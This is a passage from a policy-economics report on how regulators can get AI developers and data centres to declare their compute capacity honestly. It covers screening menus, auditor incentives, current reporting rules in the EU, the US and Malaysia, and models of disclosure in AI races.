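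A safety regulator usually cannot pay subsidies. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, remove subsidies from the same model and give conditions under which the best policy is a single price cap that does not depend on the firm's report. A compute regulator would have to offer other benefits instead, such as lighter duties or faster permits.

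Suppose it offers a light regime to firms that declare at most 20,000 chips. The light regime costs a firm 2 million dollars a year in duties and another 1 million for giving auditors full access to its records and sites. The full regime costs 10 million and requires no such access. An honest small firm chooses the light regime and saves 7 million. A firm with 100,000 chips would save the same amount by posing as small, but would lose 50 million if the auditors found its other chips. It chooses the full regime only if the auditors' chance of finding them is at least

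7 / 50 = 14 percent.

With a lower chance, both firms choose the light regime and the regulator cannot tell them apart.

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a newspaper article from March 2026, Fryer proposes a similar choice for AI developers. A developer could either open itself completely to a certified auditor in return for lighter duties, or disclose nothing and pay for any harm it causes, even if it was not careless. Safe developers should prefer the audit, and dangerous ones should avoid it because the auditor would expose them. Fryer argues that regulators often cannot observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that badly designed rules can do harm. He says companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose more fairly than people did, because the legal risk was not worth taking.

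One objection is that some developers cannot pay for the harm they might do. Suppose two developers each have assets of €200 million. One has a 1 percent chance of causing €10 billion of damage and the other a 0.1 percent chance. The expected damage is €100 million from the first and €10 million from the second. But neither developer can lose more than its assets, so the expected cost of liability is €2 million for the first and €0.2 million for the second. If the audit costs €3 million, both choose liability and the regulator learns nothing. Compulsory insurance for the full damage would make liability expensive enough, but only if the insurer could tell the two developers apart.

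A start-up may also not know how dangerous its system is, in which case its choice reveals only what it believes about the danger. This is less of a problem for compute capacity, because a firm usually knows roughly how many chips it uses.

Rules with several requirements raise a further objection. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that can test an AI service only from the outside. Each provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu, and the licence limits its earnings according to the test results. The regulator wants every provider that meets the requirements to expect a profit, and every other provider to expect none and stay out. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists only if every random mixture of failing services also fails (and, as a technical condition, the set of failing services includes its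 boundary).

Suppose a service must answer more than 60 percent of questions correctly for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90 percent for the first group and 50 percent for the second, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A provider that picks one of the two with equal probability for each question scores 70 percent for both groups and passes. Under any licence, its expected earnings are the average of what it would earn from each model alone, so if neither model can recover the entry fee, the mixture cannot either. The regulator must therefore either admit at least one failing model or keep out a service that passes.

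A checklist often has this problem, but a limit on a single average figure does not. A regulator that wants firms to sort themselves by capacity should therefore prefer one clear measure to a long list of tests. Singh and colleagues assume that the evidence comes from the service itself, so their result does not apply to chips that a firm never shows.

### When today's figure sets tomorrow's burden

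A firm may hide capacity even if declaring it would do the firm no immediate harm. If it expects the regulator to base future duties on this year's figure, it has a reason to keep that figure low. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The classic case is Soviet planning, where factory managers held back production because they could expect a higher target the next year if they exceeded the current one.

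Suppose a firm with 100,000 chips files its first declaration under a law that imposes no duties yet. The firm suspects that the government will later charge 100 dollars a year for each chip in that declaration. Declaring only 20,000 would then save it 8 million dollars a year, or 40 million over five years. The regulator promises not to use the figures this way, but the firm thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the promise will not be kept. Over those five years, an honest declaration therefore has an expected cost of 12 million dollars more than the false one.

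The firm may doubt the promise even if it trusts the officials who made it. Once a regulator knows which firms are large, it does its job less well if it ignores that information. A later government may also change the policy, and another agency may demand the data.

A legal ban on other uses of the figures is more credible than a promise because getting around it takes a new law or a court case. A statistical office could also collect the figures and give the regulator only totals, but a safety regulator would then not know which firm to visit. Regulators could instead fix each firm's duties for several years, as some utility regulators do with price caps. This delays the ratchet effect but doesn't remove it, since firms will still want to look small just before the next review.

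Rapid growth makes the problem somewhat less serious for AI firms than for Soviet factories. When the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, a capacity figure reported three years ago is a poor basis for setting this year's duties. But the regulator can still use it to decide which firms to watch, and a firm may also want to avoid being watched.

### Too few inspectors

All of these schemes require a reasonable chance that false reports will be discovered, and regulators have few people to look for them. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The agency makes about 1,500 checks a year on how buyers use controlled goods, although exporters ship millions of controlled items. Salehi (2026), in *When Oversight Findings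 Lead to More Oversight*, describes a Commerce Department audit that found officials were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

The US administration has requested 450 million dollars for the Bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap. A higher fine can make up for a low chance of discovery only up to a point. If the chance of discovery is 2 percent, the fine would have to be €25 billion to deter a firm that gains €500 million.

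Grunewald therefore proposes that private auditors carry out most of the inspections. The Bureau would accredit them and approve their inspection plans, and importers of certain goods would have to hire one. For AI chips, he estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. At that rate, all 1,500 of the Bureau's yearly checks would cover only about 1.8 million chips. He estimates that the Bureau would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

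### What happened when auditors no longer depended on their clients

Under Grunewald's proposal, auditors would work for the companies they inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether this affects what auditors report, using pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

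These safeguards had little effect. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. When independent engineers repeated a sample of the readings, they found that 29 percent of audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

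The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

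Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

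Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They expect the changes to reinforce one another. Without repeat checks, for example, auditors could collect the higher pay and still accept bribes. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

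The new rules did not lead more plants to file reports. In both years, about 30 percent of the plants under them submitted nothing, much the same as in the other group. Some had closed or disputed that the law applied to them, and others risked the penalty. Independent compute auditors would probably report more honestly on the sites they visit, but they would not by themselves reveal undeclared sites.

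### Auditors for compute

Under Grunewald's proposal, the importer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat. The Bureau could penalise an auditor that did not carry out its approved plan, but Gujarat's regulator could also punish auditors. Grunewald wants auditors to compete on efficiency, but in Gujarat competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly, because plants wanted favourable rather than accurate reports.

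He estimates that the inspections would cost at most about 2.5 million dollars a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. With 840 inspections a year, that is about 3,000 dollars each, which seems low for sending someone who can recognise a replica server to a foreign data centre. If auditors bid even less for the work, the Bureau should suspect that they are skipping some of it.

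The Bureau could copy the Gujarat reforms by charging importers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and repeating a fifth of the inspections with a different team. At Grunewald's prices, the repeat inspections would add about half a million dollars a year per million chips, bringing the total cost to 0.006 percent of the purchase price. Even if each inspection cost ten times as much, the total would be well under 0.1 percent.

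The choice of auditor matters too. Grunewald would allow accounting firms, companies that test and certify products, specialised start-ups and chip manufacturers to apply to be auditors. A manufacturer knows its own chips best, but it earns money from the customers it would be auditing and may not want to lose a large buyer. An accounting firm could have a similar conflict if it also sold tax advice to the importer.

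### Paying people to report false declarations

Rewards for whistleblowers can raise the chance of discovery without more inspectors. Suppose ten people know about a hidden site, and each independently has a 2.7 percent chance of reporting it while the concealment lasts. The chance of discovery is then 24 percent, the level needed to deter the firm with €70 billion in turnover.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. Ten percent of a €2.1 billion fine would be €210 million, enough to compensate almost anyone for the loss of a career. But for the firm with €100 million in turnover, 10 percent of the largest possible fine is €1.5 million, which an engineer with valuable shares in the firm might well turn down. A low cap on fines therefore weakens deterrence both directly and by limiting what a regulator can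 offer the people who know about the hidden chips. The regulator could avoid this second problem by paying a fixed minimum reward from public funds, whatever fine it collects.

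## The reporting rules that governments have made

Few governments have written rules that require firms to state their compute capacity, and two American attempts ended before firms had to comply. Most rules now in force require related information, such as the computation used in a training run, a building's electricity use or customers' nationality. How much a regulator can learn from a rule depends on which figure it requires, whether the firm knows that figure, who checks it, and what happens to firms that fail to report or lie.

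| Rule | What firms must report | Who is covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule of September 2024 | Large clusters and training runs, every quarter | US companies above 10²⁰ operations per second or 10²⁶ operations | Lost its basis in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed, or will pass, the training threshold | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
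| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Energy use and related figures, every year | Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | Safety plans and serious incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and serious incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
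| US remote-access rule of November 2026 | Some shipments every month, and customer checks on request | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Malaysia's planned declarations | Imported GPUs and electricity use | Data centres with chips under US export controls | Bill expected in 2027 |

### Two American rules that lapsed

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports were to disclose each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The order came closer than any other American measure to requiring a general declaration of compute capacity.

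The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed rules in September 2024. According to *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, US companies would have had to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and on any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. The Bureau would then have sent them questions about their hardware, their plans for the next six months, who held the finished models and how those models had performed in safety tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer.

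A firm knows the peak rate of its own clusters, so it could easily have reported it. But the proposal excluded sparsity without fixing a bit length, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 50,000 at 8 bits. The threshold also applied to each cluster, not to a firm's total. A firm with three separate clusters of 40,000 H100s would not have had to report any of its 120,000 chips, unless it used one of the clusters for a training run above 10²⁶ operations. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, a run of that size would take one cluster 72 days.

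The Bureau would have checked a report mainly by questioning the firm that filed it. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, under which anyone who wilfully fails to file a required report can be fined up to 10,000 dollars, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is too small to deter a large AI firm, so any deterrence would have come from the prison term.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had made the proposal final.

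The second attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published five days before the revocation. It would have let a foreign customer receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Customers who reached the cap would have had to notify the Bureau, according to a summary on the legal news website JD Supra. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

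The rescission also ended validated end-user status for foreign data centres and the twice-yearly reports that came with it. The general version of the scheme survives. A firm that built an inventory system to comply with any of these rules has lost part of its investment and may prepare more slowly for the next rule.

### Laws that count training and not chips

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Act does not require the developer to say how many chips it controls.

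The Commission can still infer something about capacity, because developers must document the computation and time they used for training and provide these figures on request. If a run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, the chips performed about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on average. The developer must then have had at least 3,900 H100s, or about 9,600 if it achieved 40 percent utilisation. Like a count of chips in one building, this is only a minimum.

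A developer cannot avoid the Act by not reporting a model, because the Commission can designate an unreported model if it learns of it. The Commission can also demand information and test models. The fines described earlier apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as missing ones, and the Commission has been able to impose them on developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Punishing incomplete answers is sensible in principle, but the Commission would first have to discover what a developer had left out.

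California and New York use training compute only to decide which developers their laws cover. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way, and neither law requires developers to declare their chips.

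Each developer therefore calculates for itself whether it is covered, and neither state has an inventory of chips to check the calculation against. California's penalty is at most 1 million dollars per violation, and New York's is 1 million for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. By the deterrence formula, a single fine in either state would not deter a developer that saves 10 million dollars by reporting 9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.1 × 10²⁶, even if discovery were certain. The developer might still worry about its reputation, or about being fined for several violations at once.

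### Electricity reports in Europe

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance every year. That is enough power to run roughly 350 to 400 H100s, and about a twentieth of the size at which analysts can reliably recognise a data centre from space. Operators know the figures because they meter and pay for their electricity, and a government can compare the reports with the utility's records.

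Operators also report power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses, according to TechTarget's *Regulation watch*, an interview with the business professor Subodha Kumar. Kumar considers a ratio between 1.1 and 1.2 excellent and anything above 1.7 poor. A site that draws 10 megawatts has about 9.1 megawatts for computing at a ratio of 1.1, but only 5.9 at 1.7. A regulator that knew only the total could therefore misjudge the site's capacity by about half.

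The directive is nevertheless a poor way to track chips. It is meant to save energy, and an AI cluster and a bank's ordinary servers can produce identical figures. Operators report each site separately, so nobody adds up what one firm controls across several countries, and a landlord may file the report for its tenants' machines. Each member state sets its own penalties. Kumar says the Commission is preparing a rating scheme and minimum standards, which would give operators a new reason to make their sites look efficient but no obvious reason to hide chips.

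### The American rule on rented chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency is still collecting comments on it.

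A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. National Law Review converts the threshold into 758 of Nvidia's H100s, or 334 B200s or 223 B300s, which are newer chips.

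That is a small amount of computing power. At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold in the lapsed 2024 proposal was about 130 times higher, measured at 16 bits. A low threshold makes it harder to stay below it by splitting a large order among several data centres. It also means many more firms have to examine their customers.

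The required figure is unusual because it depends on who uses the chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s and no covered customers is below the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 to a single Chinese company is above it. The operator can work out the figure from its contracts, at least for direct customers, but the supplier needs the operator's help to work it out and decide whether it needs a licence.

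TPP also measures a rate, so it doesn't account for how long the chips are used. On a plain reading, a data centre that lets a Chinese company use 800 H100s for a day crosses the threshold, but one that rents out 700 for a year stays below it while providing about 320 times as much computation.

Operators cannot stay under the limit by splitting their chips among several buildings, because the Bureau counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten linked sites that each rent 100 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the limit, but ten unconnected firms could each rent 700 to the same Chinese company, 7,000 in total, without any firm exceeding the limit. Morrison Foerster already advises operators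 with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve covered customers.

How to count several customers at one site is less clear. Suppose a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the Bureau adds up everything that covered companies can use, which would put the total of 900 over the threshold. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track compute for each customer group. Counted that way, the site might seem to be below the threshold, though a cautious operator would use the total.

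### When a data centre refuses to answer

Suppliers must ask foreign data centres how they check their customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls those customers. Suppliers must also be able to show the Bureau the answers. If a data centre will not or cannot answer, the rule, as quoted in National Law Review, treats this as a "red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a forbidden use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence, which the Bureau may refuse.

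This gives legal force to the sceptical reading of silence in Milgrom's model. A chip supplier would otherwise have little reason to be so sceptical, since it wants the sale. The Bureau has in effect told suppliers what to infer from silence and made them liable if they ignore that inference. Ignorance is a poor defence because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

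The presumption is cruder than Dye's model because it treats data centres that cannot answer the same as those that refuse to. Suppose ten data centres fail to answer, three because they serve Chinese companies above the threshold and seven because they promised their customers confidentiality or never asked who owned those customers. Suppliers must presume that all ten serve such companies. This is unfair to the seven, but it gives them a strong reason to renegotiate their contracts and start keeping records. If they do, a failure to answer will be stronger evidence that a data centre serves a Chinese company above the threshold.

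A false answer is harder to deal with than a refusal. If a data centre shows a supplier forty customer files, all in order, and leaves out the forty-first, the supplier may be satisfied and the presumption never applies. Checks on ownership also depend on what the customer discloses. The Bureau made the problem harder by including indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary even when the data centre's customer is not from a covered country, if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The operator would therefore need to know who its customers' customers are, and the supplier would need to confirm that the operator has this information.

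The threat also weakens once the chips have arrived, because an operator that doesn't need another shipment can ignore its supplier's questions. The Bureau therefore treats a later change of use as a new transfer that requires a licence. Whoever has the chips must get the licence, and WilmerHale notes that this can include an operator that had no part in importing them. Suppliers must warn their customers about this duty, but they may never find out if an operator quietly starts renting to a Chinese company.

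US export law punishes violations more heavily than the two state laws do. The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars if that is more, and wilful offenders can go to prison for up to 20 years. Because the penalty grows with the sale, small firms do not benefit from a low cap. If a supplier's profit is a share *m* of the price, the civil penalty deters an illegal sale when the chance of discovery is at least

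*m* / 2.

A 25 percent chance of a penalty deters a chip designer that keeps half of the price as profit, and a 5 percent chance deters a server builder that keeps a tenth. These figures don't account for any future business the supplier hopes to win from the customer, and a small reseller could go bankrupt before paying the penalty.

### Monthly reports on shipments

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because the Bureau sees a high risk that chips there will be diverted. Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they are reported. The supplier must file these reports, not the company receiving the chips, contrary to some summaries.

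A report is due on the first business day of the month after the transaction. According to the National Law Review (2026), it must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The supplier knows nearly all of this from its sales records, and a false report would conflict with its invoices. The Bureau could also compare the reports with the receiving country's import statistics.

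These are the closest thing in current US rules to declarations of capacity. If an American cloud company receives 20,000 B200s in Malaysia in each of three months, the reports show additions totaling 2.16 billion TPP, equal to about 136,000 H100s. But the reports cover deliveries, not stocks, so they leave out chips that arrived before the rule took effect and would not show that a company had later moved chips to another country or scrapped them. Their listed contents also omit serial numbers, which the Bureau would need to track individual chips.

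Suppliers must also file a report to use an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose which products or posts shoppers and social-media users see. The exemption lets a data centre serve a covered company above the threshold without a licence if the chips run only these systems. According to Katten, the report must name the customer and state the TPP provided and the checks performed. The supplier thus gives the Bureau a capacity figure in return for not needing a licence, much like the menus of obligations described earlier.

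The exemption depends on how the GPUs are used, and the supplier would have to rely largely on the data centre's word about that. The same GPUs could run a product recommender during the day and train a language model at night. A regulator could ask for job logs or power measurements as evidence. Katten also finds a contradiction in the published text, where the introduction suggests that operators serving recommender systems may continue for only 90 days without a licence. It recommends that firms confirm the exemption is available before relying on it.

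### Gaps and legal doubts

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that cannot rent 800 H100s in Johor without a licence may still be able to rent them in Virginia, at least under this rule. National Law Review draws this conclusion from the definitions in the export regulations. An American operator would be easily accessible to US courts and inspectors, but the rule does not require it to report to the Bureau.

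Foreign data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale objects that the Bureau does not say which existing prohibition these licences would lift, and doubts that the Bureau has legal authority for every part of the rule. The Bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations, and it supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access. The bill has not become law.

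The Bureau now also says that one part of the restriction has applied since 2023, when suppliers began to need a licence to export advanced chips "for" a Chinese company. The Bureau reads this as having always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the exclusive user or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It urges firms that broke this requirement to report themselves.

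Many of these firms will have relied on the Bureau's earlier advice, and uncertainty about the penalty weakens their incentive to confess. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before confessing. The new reading may also make firms more wary of future declarations. If an agency can decide that conduct it once seemed to allow was illegal all along, firms have less reason to trust a promise that their capacity figures won't be used against them.

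Disagreement within the government may weaken enforcement. The Bureau says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies were divided over whether to issue the rule. The Bureau still has to enforce it with the small inspection staff described earlier.

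The terms may still change, since the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. They had not changed by 3 December, when Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) described the same threshold and exemption. It is too early for a record of compliance, because the first deadline for existing data centres has not passed.

### Malaysia's planned declarations

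The Bureau has also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. Malaysia, one of the five countries that now need licences, has announced that data centres will have to declare their chips.

Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's minister for investment, trade and industry, said on 12 November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. He later clarified that the rule would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in parliament in 2027. It has not published penalties or said who would check the figures.

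The declarations would therefore help the United States enforce its export controls more than they would help Malaysia measure its own compute capacity. An operator could fill a hall with chips outside US controls and declare none of them. Malaysian officials would still see the hall's electricity use. If a site drew 14 megawatts but its operator had declared only 2,000 H100s, which need about 2.8 megawatts, officials could ask what the rest of the power was for.

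Investigators also need to compare a firm's imports with the equipment at its sites, and a declaration of imports would supply only the first figure. That comparison raised the suspicion about Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. Malaysian authorities are still verifying its local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and the police are investigating. A useful declaration would also state how many chips are on the site today and what happened to the others.

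The ministry does not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, the information that matters most under the American rule. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that this was understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose it before and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He wants a secure channel for operators to report without exposing commercial secrets.

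Colocation operators provide space, power and cooling for other firms' machines. Tan notes that they may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, so confidentiality would not solve the problem for them. Suppose an operator leases 2 megawatts of its building to a company that installs 1,400 H100s there and rents them through a reseller to a Chinese developer. The operator knows the company and its electricity use, but perhaps not the reseller or the developer. If it did not import the chips, a reporting duty on importers would not cover it, and a duty on operators would require information it may not have.

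Malaysia could split the reporting duty so that each firm reports what it knows. The building's operator would list its tenants and their electricity use, each tenant would declare its chips and customers, and each reseller would name the firms it serves. Officials could then compare the lists. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, H100s reach the American threshold at about 1.1 megawatts, and newer chips reach it with less power. An operator could therefore at least identify the tenants that might reach the threshold, and officials could start by asking those tenants for their customer records.

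The Malaysian government has reason to be lenient, because data centres accounted for 35 percent of the investment it approved between January and September 2026, and developers may prefer a country that requires less reporting. But it also has reason to be strict, because American restrictions could cut off the chips those data centres need. The US deadline for existing services will probably pass before Malaysia has a law in place, so for now the Bureau will depend on suppliers and the data centres themselves to learn who uses the chips.

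## What disclosure does to rivals and to the pace of development

Disclosing an accurate capacity figure can still do harm, depending on who receives it and how they use it. If a developer declares 500,000 chips, a safety regulator may use the figure to decide which training runs to examine, but a cloud company may use it to charge the developer more, and a rival may respond by ordering 600,000 chips.

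### Regulators, rivals and the public

If only the regulator receives the figure, rivals have no new reason to speed up or slow down. The regulator can still apply thresholds and choose sites to inspect. But journalists and other outsiders cannot help check the figure by spotting sites missing from the firm's list, because they never see it.

If rivals also receive firms' capacity figures, each firm can check whether the others are keeping to any restraint they have promised. Each also learns something about how close the race is, which may tempt it to cut corners. Sharing the figures can also harm competition, because a few large firms that know one another's capacity can more easily restrict supply and keep prices high.

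A regulator cannot publish a figure without informing the firm's rivals. Investors, suppliers, local residents and anyone who might want to attack a data centre can also see it.

### What firms lose, and how to limit it

Firms have three main reasons to object to disclosure. It may reveal their commercial plans, weaken them in negotiations and expose their sites.

A large order of chips gives rivals a clue to what a firm will launch and when. If the firm also reports how it divides its chips between research and customers, rivals can estimate how much it spends to serve each customer.

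Disclosure may cost developers the most when they negotiate with suppliers. A developer that rents 100,000 chips at 2 dollars an hour pays about 1.75 billion dollars a year. If its supplier learns that the developer has no other chips to fall back on and raises the price by 10 percent, the developer pays another 175 million dollars a year. A developer with plenty of spare capacity would gain from disclosing its capacity.

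Disclosing the addresses of data centres can help thieves, spies and saboteurs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, mention proposals under which the United States and China would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. A list of sites has military value to governments that think this way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a related argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency that proves compliance can threaten a country's security. The concern is weaker for the largest campuses, which anyone can find in permits and satellite images.

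Confidential filing deals with all three objections as long as the regulator keeps the files safe. A single database of every firm's chips and addresses would be a more attractive target than the firms' separate records, so the regulator should probably store addresses apart from chip counts and let few people see both.

A regulator can publish the firms' combined total, but this works badly in a concentrated industry. If two firms have 1.5 million chips between them, the one with 600,000 can subtract its own and learn that its rival has 900,000. With three firms, each learns only what the other two have together. For this reason, statistical offices often withhold totals that cover very few firms. Broad bands, such as 200,000 to 500,000 chips, hide more but make growth harder to see.

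Publishing capacity figures after a delay protects a firm's current plans and still leaves a public record. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power was quadrupling each year, so a figure published a year late would show about a quarter of what the firm had by then. The published record can also give a site's region or country instead of its address.

All of these measures work by keeping information from rivals. Whether that is also good for safety depends on how rivals would behave if they had the information.

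### When firms learn that a race is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI system and can go faster by neglecting safety. It finds that the danger is greater when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

A simple version of the model has two teams. Each has a skill level between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the higher value of skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and nothing otherwise.

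If neither team knows either skill level, both choose a safety level of 0.5. A slightly higher level would make a team's victory safer but reduce its chance of winning enough to cancel the gain. The probability of disaster is therefore 50 percent.

If both skill levels are public and one team leads by *d*, the trailing team could abandon safety entirely, so the leader can maintain a safety level of only *d* and still win. The average lead between two random skill levels is one third, so the average probability of disaster rises to about 67 percent. Public information makes the leader more careful only if the lead exceeds 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other three quarters, the leader learns that the race is close and takes more risk than it would have without that information.

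*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that information has more mixed effects in a model where a lead improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing victory. Rivals that discover they are far apart take less risk, while those that discover they are close take more. Disclosure is most likely to be harmful when even a small lead is decisive.

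In both models, firms' capabilities are hidden. A chip count is only a rough guide to capability, so two firms that publish similar counts might conclude that they are nearly tied when one is well ahead. The leader would then cut corners unnecessarily.

Disclosing a chip count at least gives rivals no technology, unlike disclosing a research result. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a first stage that may turn out to be impossible. A firm that solves it early announces the solution to claim the reward, although its rival can then start on the second stage too. A firm that solves it late keeps quiet about this step in capability, hoping that the rival will give up.

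### Racing, pacing and the hidden lag

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several other AI companies soon supported the idea. In a statement, 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies also urged the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would need. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect existing firms' profits.

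Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without being forced to. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster ends their profits for good.

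A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace themselves at the speed of safety, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*) but the danger disappears. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount the future, and suppose for simplicity that the hazard above the threshold is a constant *h*. Per unit of current profit, the two courses are worth

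pacing: 1 / [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]

racing: 1 / [*r* + *h* − (*α* − *β*)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Below this level, each firm would rather race even if it could see everything the other did, and the two cannot both keep pacing indefinitely.

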